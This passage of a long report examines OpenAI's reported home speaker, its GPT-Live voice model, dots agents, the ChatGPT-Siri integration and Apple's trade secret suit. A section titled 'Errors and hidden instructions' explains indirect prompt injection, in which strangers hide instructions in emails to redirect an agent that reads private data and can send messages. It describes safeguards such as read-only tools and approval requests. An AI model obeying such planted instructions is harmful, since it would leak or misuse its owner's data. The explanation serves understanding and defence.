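| 9 February 2026 | OpenAI, in the iyO case (MacRumors) | No date | Not before the end of February 2027 |
| 20 February 2026 | The Information, unnamed sources (Reuters) | No date | February 2027 at the earliest |
| 13 July 2026 | Bloomberg (Mendes) | 2026 | 2027 |
| 22 July 2026 | Forlini and Herrera | No date | As early as 2027 |
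| 29 July 2026 | Brockman, on the record (Gangwar) | "Soon", without saying which | "Soon", without saying which |
| 6 August 2026 | Bloomberg, unnamed sources (Android Authority) | No date | 2027 |

The dates reported since January 2026 hardly conflict once the unveiling is separated from the sale. OpenAI planned to show the speaker in 2026 and sell it in 2027. News reports were less consistent in their wording. Axios first wrote that OpenAI aimed to "debut" the device in 2026, but four days later Axios' *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming. Here's what we know so far* (2026) reported that it would be "released" in the second half of the year. Lehane had been more careful, calling the timing "most likely" and adding, "We will see how things advance," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Timeline for Its First-Ever Hardware Reveal*.

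The speaker may still have been delayed. MacRumors wrote that OpenAI originally aimed to ship before the end of 2026, and the September 2025 reports gave a target of late 2026 or early 2027. The Financial Times also warned in autumn 2025 that unsolved problems could hold up the launch. The speaker has slipped at least two months from the original goal, and the delay would be most of a year if it went on sale late in 2027.

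In its February filing, OpenAI gave the court an earliest launch date rather than a target. "Not before the end of February" is compatible with a release in March or in November. OpenAI also told the court that it had no packaging or marketing materials for the device. It had a reason to make the launch sound distant, because a product far from sale made the hearing it wanted to postpone less urgent, but that doesn't make its statements false.

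At the start of December 2026, OpenAI had not yet unveiled the speaker. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* described the company on 28 November as preparing to enter the hardware market, and two days later MacDailyNews' *OpenAI countersues Apple, alleging trade secret theft and supplier pressure* (2026) said it was still developing its devices. OpenAI had less than four weeks left to meet the schedule given by Lehane and Bloomberg. Missing it would embarrass the company but might not affect buyers, since a January unveiling would still leave time for a spring release. In February, the company said it would replace the name "io" and share the new one later, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops ‘io’ Branding for Planned AI Hardware*.

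### Manufacturers, volumes and costs

In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had contracted Luxshare, a Chinese company that assembles iPhones and AirPods, and had approached Goertek, another Chinese supplier to Apple, about components such as speaker modules. The summary of The Verge's article does not specify which device Luxshare would build. Around the start of 2026, Taiwan's Economic Daily News reported that Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that also assembles iPhones, would replace Luxshare as the manufacturer of OpenAI's device. Hiring Apple's suppliers saves OpenAI years of learning, but it also makes OpenAI dependent on companies that have good reason to keep Apple happy.

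In counterclaims filed on 27 November 2026, OpenAI accused Apple of pressing shared suppliers to identify the people assigned to OpenAI's projects and, in at least one case, to stop or change their work. MacDailyNews reported one example, in which a finishing company moved OpenAI's anodizing to an overnight shift after Apple objected to the two customers sharing chemical tanks. Apple denies the allegations. Anodizing, an electrochemical treatment used mostly on aluminium, hardens the surface and lets it take colour. If the account is right, a supplier was already treating metal parts for OpenAI, which fits Bloomberg's description of the body. Metal finishing is also a subject of Apple's lawsuit.

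OpenAI has not published a production target for the speaker. Volume affects the price, because a company spreads fixed costs such as moulds, tools and engineering over every unit it makes. Those fixed costs include staff salaries. The Information reported that more than 200 people were working on the devices in February 2026, and the hardware group was about twice that size by July.

The 2026 memory chip shortage raises the cost of nearly any new gadget. In January, HotHardware's *OpenAI's Mysterious Hardware Device Finally Has A Launch Timeframe* called Lehane's hedging about timing unsurprising, given a hardware market "in a constant state of flux". How much the shortage affects the speaker depends on where the AI runs. A model has to be in memory while it runs. One with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per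 parameter. A speaker that leaves the main model on OpenAI's servers can work with much less memory.

Forlini and Herrera write that technology firms want AI to run mostly on the device, so that it depends less on a connection. But expensive memory is a reason to build a cheaper speaker that sends more of its microphone and camera data to OpenAI. The memory shortage may also have contributed to the rise in the reported price between February and August, though the metal body and motors could also explain it. The shortage would matter more for a phone replacement, since phones need far more memory than speakers.

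## The voice assistant the devices are meant to run

OpenAI has shown far more of its assistant than of its hardware. By December 2026, ChatGPT users could try most of the software a talking home device would need. The comparison with Jarvis, the household AI in the *Iron Man* films, gives a rough list of what that software would do. Jarvis converses naturally with Tony Stark, remembers his habits and projects, operates the machines in his house, and speaks up unasked when something is wrong.

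Brockman described much the same combination to Alex Kantrowitz in a live interview published on 1 July 2026. According to CEOInterviews.AI's transcript, he said that people want "almost no interface" and would like to talk to "a persistent entity of some form" that gets things done for them. It would keep looking for ways to help, so its user might wake up to an organised inbox. When Kantrowitz raised the hardware, Brockman said only, "It certainly has been publicly reported." He preferred to talk about a single agent with access to the user's context. One passage compares a device to a telephone, which is a way to reach a person rather than the person themselves. The passage seems to be Brockman's, although the transcript runs it into Kantrowitz's question. On that view, the speaker would be one of several ways to reach the same assistant.

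Altman has talked more about the assistant acting without being asked. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase* reported his prediction, at an OpenAI event for businesses, that "proactive AI" running constantly in the background would follow chatbots and agents. On 29 September 2026 he presented such a product, a set of personal agents named dots. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that he described it as "like an AI helper that always has your back" and said it was inspired by the films people watched growing up.

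OpenAI has not announced which software the speaker will run. Dots and the company's voice system, GPT-Live, are likely candidates, but OpenAI's launch announcements for GPT-Live do not mention the speaker.

### From three models to one

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the original ChatGPT voice feature chained three models. A speech recogniser turned the user's words into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a speech synthesiser read it aloud. Each model could start only after the previous one finished. The transcript also lost the speaker's tone, so "Great, another delay" looked the same whether the person was pleased or furious. When OpenAI introduced its GPT-4o model in May 2024, it reported that this chain had an average delay of 2.8 seconds with a smaller language model and 5.4 seconds with a larger one.

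People reply much more quickly. In a 2009 comparison of ten languages led by the linguist Tanya Stivers, the gap between a question and its answer averaged about 200 milliseconds. That is too little time to plan a sentence from scratch, so listeners must start preparing their answers while the other person is still talking.

GPT-4o took in and produced sound directly, which preserved tone and cut the average delay to 320 milliseconds, according to OpenAI. It still worked in turns. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that a small separate model, the turn detector, had to decide that the user had finished before the large model could begin. It could cut the user off by guessing too early or make the reply feel sluggish by guessing too late. Because it relied on silence, it could mistake a pause to think for the end of a sentence. Brockman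 called this arrangement "a hack" in the Kantrowitz interview.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* notes that the term comes from telecommunications. A telephone is full-duplex, unlike a walkie-talkie. The model processes incoming sound continuously and chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on other software, so the assistant no longer has to wait for a turn detector to register that the user has finished speaking.

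Uberti and Malkani describe the result as "sub-second responsiveness". The French laboratory Kyutai gave a more exact figure for a system of this type, reporting a delay of about 200 milliseconds in practice for Moshi, a full-duplex model it released in 2024. That matches the average human delay. But a single delay figure is less informative for a full-duplex system, because it can murmur "mhmm" before the user has finished speaking.

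### What GPT-Live can do

A model that must react many times a second has little time to reason, so OpenAI split the work between two models. GPT-Live handles the conversation. It passes harder questions to a stronger model, initially GPT-5.5, and keeps talking while that model works. OpenAI's servers set up the stronger model when the conversation starts and give it the opening context, so it has less to read when a question arrives. Uberti and Malkani admit that GPT-Live cannot fill the wait if the answer takes too long.

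The engineers' changes to the network connection matter particularly for a speaker that depends on OpenAI's servers. Starting a voice session used to take six round trips between the user's device and the server, and now takes one. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the wait falls from 300 milliseconds to 50. The 250 milliseconds saved is longer than the usual gap between speakers in a human conversation. The engineers also found a way to handle very long conversations, in which a second copy of the model loads a shortened version of the conversation and takes over without a break in the sound. This would be useful in a kitchen where people talk to the device on and off all day.

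Listening all day would be expensive, though. OpenAI has sold GPT-Live-1 to other companies for $0.05 a minute since September 2026, according to its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). At that price, 16 waking hours would cost $48, and a week would cost about as much as the speaker's reported price. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but it still has good reason not to stream audio to the model all day. A small program on the speaker would more likely control when the connection opens. It would have to infer when a conversation starts, much as the old turn detector had to infer when a turn ended.

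In OpenAI's tests, raters strongly preferred GPT-Live to the previous voice mode in conversations of five to ten minutes. On Full Duplex Bench, which tests how a system handles pauses, interruptions and the small noises listeners make, GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1, another OpenAI voice model. OpenAI also tested how it reacts to background speech and to remarks meant for someone else. Speak, a language-teaching company, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80 percent less than earlier systems. Willison (2026), a programmer who had used a preview for a few weeks, called it "very impressive".

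Being able to stay quiet is different from judging when to, as Joanna Stern's experiment with her own assistant suggested.

The launch version also lacked things the speaker would need. It did not work with live video, although the speaker reportedly has a camera. OpenAI said it hoped to add video soon. In some languages the assistant had a foreign accent or gaps in fluency. In the ChatGPT app it shows cards for weather, share prices and sports results, which a device without a screen can't show. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a safety report for a later version, GPT-Live-1.1.

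OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the report on the first version, describes software that checks both sides of a conversation as it happens and can steer the reply, play a spoken warning or end the call. On difficult prompts taken from real conversations, the new models generally did as well as the old ones or better, apart from small, statistically insignificant drops in two categories, one of them emotional reliance. At launch, GPT-Live could not run code and had no broad access to other software except through the models it delegated to, so its risks as an agent depend mostly on those models.

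### Memory and action

An assistant's memory is kept outside its model, which doesn't change when a user mentions that she hates early flights. The surrounding software saves a note or keeps the conversation, then gives the model the relevant part when it seems useful. This can fail if the software doesn't retrieve the note, or if the note is out of date because she now has a job that starts at seven and no longer minds early flights.

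Brockman told Kantrowitz that when ChatGPT launched in 2022 it had no memory and no connection to other software. OpenAI's first attempt to connect it, in 2023, "didn't work at all", he said, because the model could handle only about three connections before it began to forget things. Now it can use hundreds. He gave the example of a colleague organising an event, whose agent asked the guests about their dietary needs and drew up a seating plan.

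Proactive behaviour came later. ChatGPT Pulse, an earlier feature, used a user's email and calendar to offer help before being asked. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business and has since left, wrote in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that the assistant would be able to do more with each additional data source a user connected.

Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. When its owner isn't using it, a dot reads the connected apps to find something useful to do. It does this with tools that can't change anything, as Reynar (2026) explains in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved.

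Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, writes that she had rarely found a helpful use for agents until her dot began sending her observations that "honestly amazed" her. Her experience is encouraging, but she is a technology reporter, and an agent that reads messages may suit her working life better than it would suit most people's. At first only subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could use dots because, Altman told her, they need a lot of computing power. OpenAI opened them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, after making its models more efficient. A home device with a similar assistant would have the same running costs long after the buyer had paid for the hardware.

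### A changed flight

Suppose a man in Chicago has a 2 p.m. flight to Toronto and dinner with a client there at 7. At 6:15 a.m. the airline emails him that the flight will now leave at 5:30 p.m., so he would land around 8. This example is invented for this report, but dots already do work of this kind.

| Step | Data the assistant reads | What it has to decide | Should it ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|
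| Notice the change | The airline's email and his booking | Whether the email is genuine and concerns this trip | No |
| Work out the effects | Calendar, taxi and hotel bookings | Which plans no longer fit | No |
| Tell him | The time, and perhaps who is in the room | Whether to speak, send a message or wait | No, within limits he has set |
| Look for another flight | Timetables, fares and his saved preferences | Which flights are worth offering | No |
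| Move the taxi | His taxi account | The new pick-up time | Yes, unless he has allowed it in advance |
| Write to the client | Contacts and earlier messages | What to say, and how much to explain | Yes, after showing him the draft |
| Change the flight | Airline account and payment card | Which flight to buy | Yes, every time |

The first, second and fourth steps only collect and compare information, so a mistake there does little harm until the assistant acts on it. The later steps spend money or involve other people, and he can't easily undo them. Brockman described similar levels of freedom for the colleague's event. An agent might draft the emails but be unable to send them, or it might ask the user before sending them. With enough trust, it might send them and report back. He said OpenAI has to earn that trust.

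Telling him is the step where a speaker differs most from a phone. If the assistant speaks at 6:15, it wakes his wife as well, but if it waits until breakfast, the last seat on a noon flight may be gone. Someone who shouldn't know his plans might also overhear. If he were going to Toronto for a job interview and a colleague were staying with him, announcing the trip aloud would do damage that an approval button could not prevent.

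A spoken request for approval can also leave out important terms. The assistant might ask, "Shall I move you to the noon flight for 90 dollars?" without mentioning that the new ticket has no luggage allowance. On a phone, the user could see the terms before paying. OpenAI's Wallet, which Plus subscribers in the United States can now use, makes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval, and a speaker could send the same request to its owner's phone. That would be safer, but the owner would have to look at a screen, which the speaker is supposed to let people ignore.

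### Errors and hidden instructions

Small error rates add up over a long task, which is why a model that seems excellent in conversation can still disappoint as an assistant. If an assistant gets each of the seven steps right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all seven right about 70 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, this rises to about 93 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, and a good agent may catch some of its own mistakes.

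The closest published test is Tau3, on which GPT-Live-1 ranked first in September 2026 when OpenAI paired it with GPT-6 Astra, the model that also runs dots. The test simulates spoken customer-service calls to airlines, shops and phone companies and measures the share of tasks a system completes on the first attempt. Another part has 97 banking tasks that require the system to look up information and use account tools. The ranking alone doesn't show how often the assistant fails or whether its failures are harmless, which a household would also want to know.

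Tau3 also begins with someone asking for help. A proactive assistant has to spot the task by itself, so it can raise false alarms as well as fail at real tasks. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of emails, someone who receives 50 a day would get one needless interruption daily. That interruption would be more intrusive spoken aloud by a speaker than shown as a phone notification, which the user can swipe away.

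Malicious messages are harder to deal with than honest mistakes. A language model receives its owner's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are instructions it should follow. An outsider can exploit this by hiding instructions in a message, which is called indirect prompt injection. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. The assistant in the flight example has all three, because it reads its owner's inbox, which any stranger can write to, and it can email his client.

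Such attempts are becoming more common. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a July report by the security company Check Point. Its detections of hidden instructions rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly one percent of all the prompts it observed. Check Point counted the attempts it detected, whether or not they succeeded. Some of the rise may reflect wider use of agents or better detection.

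According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users decide which apps to connect and can set Custom Rules about what a dot may do on its own. Each dot works in a protected workspace, and a separate check takes place before it acts. Keverenge writes that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, and Ortiz writes that a new screen lets users watch background tasks and stop or redirect them.

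The read-only tools may be the most useful protection. Malicious instructions in an email do much less harm when the agent reading it can't send or buy anything. The protection weakens once the owner asks the agent to act on what it has read. An approval request then helps only if it describes the action accurately and the owner pays attention, which people tend to do less after many requests. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* promotes dots as "built to handle everything", but an agent that needed approval for every action would be little help.

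### Will speech replace typing?

OpenAI shares Brockman's view that people will speak to computers for most tasks. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported in July that the company expects voice to become the main way people interact with AI. OpenAI counts more than 150 million people a week who talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation, and Brockman has put the number of ChatGPT users at a billion. If both figures count people in the same way, about 85 percent of users still don't speak to it in a given week.

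People speak faster than they type. A 2018 study of 168,000 volunteers by Aalto University in Finland and the University of Cambridge found an average typing speed of 52 words a minute, and people talk at roughly 150. Speech is therefore about three times as fast for an average typist, a little below Brockman's factor of four, and less than twice as fast for someone who types 80 words a minute.

Hearing an answer takes longer than reading it. Marc Brysbaert, a psychologist who reviewed 190 studies of reading speed in 2019, put silent reading of English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. An average typist needs 46 seconds to type a 40-word question and 16 to say it, so speaking saves 30 seconds. But a 300-word answer takes two minutes to hear and about 76 seconds to read, so the whole exchange takes about 14 seconds longer by voice. With a one-sentence answer, voice is much faster.

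The quickest way to get a long answer is therefore to speak the request and read the reply. This is a better argument for voice on computers and phones than for a device with no screen. A speaker makes most sense for short exchanges and for times when a person's hands are busy, such as while cooking.

Noise is becoming a smaller obstacle, since OpenAI reports that GPT-Live is better at following one voice through traffic or nearby conversation, but people nearby still have to hear the user talk. Forlini reports that staff at 450 of the 500 largest American companies use Wispr Flow, a dictation program, though a company counts however few of its employees use it. Wispr has designed the program to pick up whispering, partly so that people can discuss sensitive matters a foot away from a colleague. Forlini thinks this may be creepier than talking aloud. Families share rooms too, and people at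 home type many things they would not say in front of everyone, such as messages about a birthday present or questions about a rash.

The choice matters much more for some people. Voice can make a computer usable for someone who is blind, can't use their hands or has injured their wrists at a keyboard, but the same device may be useless to someone who is deaf or can't speak. Full-duplex models could help people who stammer or need time to find a word, if the models wait for them as Speak saw them do for language learners. Accents are another difficulty. In 2020 a team at Stanford University tested speech recognition from five large technology companies and found that it got about 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers, compared with 19 percent for white speakers. Today's systems are much better overall, but the average can hide a similar gap, and people whom the device often mishears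 will need a keyboard.

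## ChatGPT on other companies' devices, and why OpenAI wants its own

OpenAI wants its assistant to run on other companies' hardware as well as its own. According to IT之家, Brockman told reporters in New York on 23 July 2026 that OpenAI cared a great deal about working with other devices and services, and that a voice assistant should be one interface present on all devices. Other companies would connect through APIs, which let one company's software use another's. Brockman said the APIs OpenAI might use were still at a very early stage.

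The remarks describe a plan, and neither IT之家 nor InternetUA's *OpenAI хоче інтегрувати ChatGPT в розумні окуляри* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same briefing, mentions a partner, product or date.

### Rumours and products on sale

The nearest thing to a named pair of ChatGPT glasses comes from a leak, which is much weaker evidence than a signed contract. The leaker Roland Quandt wrote that Nothing, a London phone maker, is preparing one pair without a camera and a more advanced pair with one, according to *Nothing's first smart glasses leak reveals two very different bets* (Keverenge, 2026). The second pair could include ChatGPT and translation. Earlier reports said the company was aiming for 2027.

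The phone maker Nothing might not need a special contract. Any company can rent OpenAI's models, including GPT-Live-1, through the existing API. The device's software sends the wearer's speech to OpenAI and plays the answer, and the maker pays for the time used. InternetUA reports that some glasses already use OpenAI's models indirectly, with worse results than a direct connection would give. A gadget can also open the ChatGPT app on its owner's phone. The company took this approach in 2024, when it let owners of Nothing phones pinch an earbud to start talking to ChatGPT.

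A rented model comes without the wearer's past ChatGPT chats, saved preferences or connected accounts, unless the device maker builds something similar. OpenAI earns money from the model's use, but the wearer is the device maker's customer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, the voice model can pass hard questions to a third-party model, so a pair of glasses could use OpenAI's voice model to talk and a competitor's model to answer those questions.

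Volkswagen's use of ChatGPT is an example of a limited integration. The company announced in January 2024 that it would add ChatGPT to its voice assistant, and the feature reached European drivers that year. The car's own assistant handles each request first and forwards it anonymously to ChatGPT only if it can't answer. Volkswagen said ChatGPT would get no access to vehicle data. The integration brought OpenAI's technology to more people but gave OpenAI almost no information about them.

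The market for AI glasses is still small. In January 2026 Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, told Axios that about 10 million pairs were shipping each year. That is about 1 percent of the number of people who use ChatGPT. Amon said the rate would probably reach 100 million in 2026 or 2027, though Qualcomm sells chips for such glasses, so he had an incentive to be optimistic.

Altman has doubts about wearable cameras. "I find it very uncomfortable talking to people with a camera and a light," he said in September 2026, according to the headline of Tom's Guide's *I find it very uncomfortable talking to people with a camera*. His discomfort is in tension with Brockman's interest in other companies' glasses and with the reports that OpenAI is considering its own. The reported home speaker also has a camera and lights, though people wouldn't wear it.

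### ChatGPT inside Siri

OpenAI's best-known integration is with Apple. The two companies announced their agreement in June 2024, and Apple added ChatGPT to its assistant, Siri, that December. Users had to turn the feature on. When Siri couldn't handle a question, it offered to send the question to ChatGPT, and the answer appeared within Siri.

OpenAI got less from the iPhone integration than the size of Apple's audience suggests. It told a court in 2025 that the feature worked only on the latest iPhones and that it could train its models only on data from users who had linked a ChatGPT account, according to *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration*. Apple had also announced that OpenAI would not store requests from users without a linked account.

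Court documents that became public on 23 September 2026 show how OpenAI judged its ChatGPT integration with Apple. OpenAI had hoped for a "halo effect" from Apple's brand and more paying subscribers, according to 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times. A month after the launch, OpenAI thought the feature was off to a slow start and cut its forecast of weekly users. By the summer of 2025, it had concluded that the integration had "dramatically underperformed", according to the Financial Times as quoted in MacDailyNews' *OpenAI says Apple’s ChatGPT integration 'dramatically underperformed'* (2026).

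OpenAI asked Apple for two years of exclusivity, but Apple refused, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026). Two years from the launch would have lasted until December 2026. In January 2026, Apple agreed to use Google's Gemini models for a rebuilt Siri, as OpenAI's executives had feared. Relations had become bad enough that OpenAI considered suing Apple over the deal, according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026). Apple eventually sued OpenAI over trade secrets.

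OpenAI had a reason to play down the integration. Its account comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, filed against Apple and OpenAI in August 2025. xAI claimed that the two companies' deal harmed competition, which is harder to prove if the deal achieved little. But OpenAI says it lowered its forecast in January 2025, seven months before xAI sued, so it would not have done that to influence the case.

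The cause of the poor results is less certain. MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026) points to the opt-in process, which took several steps. But iPhone owners who wanted ChatGPT could already open its free app, which did more than the version inside Siri. Many may have declined the feature because they didn't need another way to use ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's place in Apple's software has since become smaller. In the previous version of macOS, Siri suggested passing questions to ChatGPT. In macOS 27, ChatGPT answers only if the user specifically asks for it, according to MacRumors' *Switch Siri AI for ChatGPT on Your Mac* (2026). The new Siri app on the iPhone opens with Siri and lets people switch to ChatGPT, according to a pre-release description in Mendes's *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (2026).

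ChatGPT may also lose its position as the only outside chatbot in Siri. At its June 2026 developer conference, Apple did not announce a rumoured option to add others (Pritchard, *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, 2026). But in September, someone examining Apple's code found a mechanism that lets Anthropic's Claude appear in Siri in the same way as ChatGPT, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). Apple may not release the feature, since companies sometimes write code for features that never come out.

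### What an app can do on someone else's phone

OpenAI can reach iPhone owners without Siri, through its own app. xAI argued in its lawsuit that an app lacks the "functionality, usability, and integration" that ChatGPT has with Siri, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025). xAI also said that Apple had refused to give it an integration of its own. Apple and OpenAI replied that their agreement did not stop Apple from adding other chatbots.

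xAI was right that an app has limits. Phone systems run each app in a sandbox, a closed compartment that keeps it away from other apps' data, and they ask the owner before giving it access to a sensor. The details change between versions and countries, but in outline the rules work like this:

| Ability | App on an iPhone | App on an Android phone | OpenAI's own speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen in the background | Yes, if the user starts the session in the app, but it can't wait for a wake word once closed | Similar, with a notification | Can wait for speech all day |
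| Use the camera | Generally only while the app is on the screen | Must start while the app is on the screen | Whenever OpenAI's software turns it on |
| Read other apps' data | Contacts, calendar and photos with permission, but not text messages | The owner's chosen assistant can also receive what is on the screen | Only through accounts the owner connects |
| Answer the assistant button | Siri has the side button, but some models have a second button that can open ChatGPT | The owner can choose ChatGPT | No other assistant to compete with |

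Someone who wants ChatGPT to listen while she cooks with her family, and to help when anyone asks, can open the iPhone app, start a voice session and put the phone down. An orange dot shows that the microphone is on. The session drains the battery, and a phone call will interrupt it. If she closes the app, she has to pick up the phone to start again, whereas Siri will still respond to its name. The speaker would avoid these problems as long as it was charged and in the right room.

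Acting for the user is even harder on a phone. Brockman said at the July briefing that Codex could already operate an entire computer. But Apple does not let ordinary iPhone apps operate other apps, and Google restricts the practice on Android. OpenAI's agent can use almost any program on a user's laptop, but on a phone it mostly has to work through the user's online accounts.

Regulators can change some of these limits. Since December 2025, Apple has let iPhone owners in Japan assign the side button to another voice app because of a new competition law there. The European Union can regulate virtual assistants under its Digital Markets Act, but it had not designated any by September 2026, according to *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026). If more countries followed Japan, OpenAI would have one less reason to build its own hardware.

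### The case for context

Tony Fadell, who led the development of the iPod, helped create the iPhone and founded the connected thermostat maker Nest Labs, thinks these limits explain the whole project. He told Edwards that OpenAI has to make devices because "they cannot get contextual information out of the phone". He thinks the company needs to recreate the phone's location sensor, microphones and cameras because Apple's privacy rules prevent it from getting the data they collect. He believes more context gives better and faster answers, and he described the reported phone, pendant, pen and speaker as different attempts to get it.

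Fadell worked with Ive at Apple and knows how such products are developed, but he is inferring OpenAI's motives from outside. He also overstates the restriction. An iPhone app can use the location, microphone and camera with the owner's permission. Apple mainly withholds continuous use of the sensors and access to other apps. It does so partly to protect privacy, but it also benefits when Siri can do things competing assistants can't.

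A speaker would solve only part of the problem. It could listen to a kitchen all day, but like the ChatGPT app, it couldn't read the text messages on its owner's iPhone. OpenAI can already access email and calendars through online accounts. Hardware would mostly add access to the sights and sounds of a place, which are also the most sensitive data to collect.

Fadell also expects OpenAI to want to run some of its AI on people's own devices, and doubts that Apple would give it the access it needs. Apple does let apps run AI models on the phone's chip, mostly while the app is open, so the obstacle is smaller than he suggests. Memory is also so expensive that a small speaker would be an odd first device if local processing were OpenAI's main goal.

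He imagines the likely product as "basically a stripped-out smartphone without a screen on it" that sends its data through the owner's phone. This raises another difficulty, because the device would collect its own context but still rely on Apple or Google for the connection. Eric Migicovsky, who created the Pebble smartwatch, complained in March 2025 that Apple's rules stop watches like Pebble from sending text messages through an iPhone, although the Apple Watch can. The same month, the European Commission ordered Apple to open several iPhone features to other companies' watches, headphones and similar devices. Apple challenged the order.

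This matters more for a pendant or glasses than for the first reported device, a speaker. At home, the speaker can connect directly to Wi-Fi and might need a phone only for setup. Away from home, it would need a phone's connection or its own mobile connection, and no report has mentioned it having its own.

### Control and keeping users

Anshel Sag, an analyst at the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy, gave Forlini and Herrera a broader explanation, which is that OpenAI is being forced into hardware "because it gives them more control over the user experience". The Siri integration is good evidence for this. OpenAI could improve its model, but Apple decided how people turned ChatGPT on and when Siri suggested it, and later stopped the suggestions.

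However, OpenAI was planning hardware before any of that. Altman and Ive began working together in 2023, and OpenAI bought its first stake in io in the same quarter that ChatGPT arrived in Siri. Disappointment with Apple may have made the project more urgent, but it can't have been the original reason. OpenAI also controls nearly everything inside its own app, which already has an enormous audience. A speaker adds control only when people don't want to open an app, and nobody yet knows how valuable those moments are. Sag thinks OpenAI's biggest challenge is making something compelling enough for people to buy.

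Forlini and Herrera add a commercial argument. They write that OpenAI no longer has a clear lead in AI models, and that a device would give people a reason to keep using ChatGPT even when competing models are just as good. It would also stop other companies from blocking OpenAI's access to its users. OpenAI itself gave some support for this argument when it told the court in the xAI case that its market share had been falling as Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI's chatbot, Grok, won users, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI may have overstated the point, since it helped its defence.

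Switching from one chatbot app to another takes a few minutes. Someone who has spent $350 on a speaker that runs only ChatGPT will probably keep using it for a while, but they can still use Claude or Gemini on their phone. What ChatGPT remembers about them may be a stronger reason to stay than the speaker itself, and those memories build up in the app as well.

Phones also reach far more ChatGPT users than OpenAI's own device would at first. If OpenAI sold 10 million speakers in the first year, an excellent result for a newcomer, and each went to a different ChatGPT user, about 99 percent of ChatGPT's users would still not have one. Scientific American rightly treats ChatGPT's existing audience as an advantage for OpenAI in selling devices, but the size of that audience is also a sign of how well OpenAI does without its own devices.

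Unlike with an app, OpenAI has to pay for a device's parts before it knows how many people will buy it, and then handle returns and repairs. Even popular devices can lose money. Amazon's devices business, which makes Echo speakers and Kindle readers, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2024. Amazon had put its assistant in millions of homes, but people mostly used it for free things such as timers and music. OpenAI is better placed in one respect, because many of its users already pay for a subscription.

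### Supplying companies and competing with them

If OpenAI carries out both plans, it will sell its technology to device makers while competing with them. Microsoft was in the same position in 2012, when it launched the Surface tablet. It warned investors that Surface would compete with the computer makers that bought Windows, and that this might weaken their commitment to Windows. JT Wang, the chairman of the Taiwanese computer maker Acer, publicly urged Microsoft to reconsider. The early Surface sold badly, and in 2013 Microsoft took a $900 million charge, mainly for unsold stock of the cheaper model. The computer makers complained, and some began making laptops that ran Google's software, but they kept selling Windows machines.

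Google had a similar experience with phones. It has sold the Pixel since 2016 while giving Android to Samsung and many others, and those companies stayed with Android.

Both precedents show that a supplier can compete with its customers and keep them, but Windows and Android were very hard to replace. A device maker that left either one lost the programs its buyers wanted to run. A glasses maker that uses OpenAI's models through an API can switch to another company's with far less work, and Apple has already shown that a large customer will do so. OpenAI therefore risks more by annoying its partners than Microsoft did.

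On the other hand, a maker may struggle to find a supplier that doesn't also compete with it, since Google sells its own devices too. The order of OpenAI's products could also help, because a home speaker doesn't compete directly with glasses, and The Information estimated that OpenAI's own glasses would not be ready for mass production until 2028. If Nothing releases glasses with ChatGPT in 2027, it would have perhaps a year before OpenAI became a direct competitor.

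## Apple's trade secret lawsuit

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, after two years as its best-known partner. Apple (2026) filed the 41-page complaint, *Apple Inc. v. Chang Liu et al*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Edward Davila is hearing it as case 5:26-cv-07078. The defendants are two OpenAI entities, io Products, OpenAI's hardware chief Tang Tan, and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who spent eight years at Apple before joining OpenAI in January 2026. Apple did not sue Ive or LoveFrom. In a footnote, Apple states that the case is unrelated to the agreement that put ChatGPT into its software.

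Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February 2026 to ask how OpenAI was keeping Apple's confidential information out of its business, and that OpenAI never replied. Apple kept investigating. Much of its evidence consists of messages that employees left on Apple-owned laptops, so the complaint is detailed about individuals and much vaguer about what happened inside OpenAI. Fortune (2026) drew the same contrast between the claims against Liu and Tan and those against OpenAI.

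### What Apple has to prove

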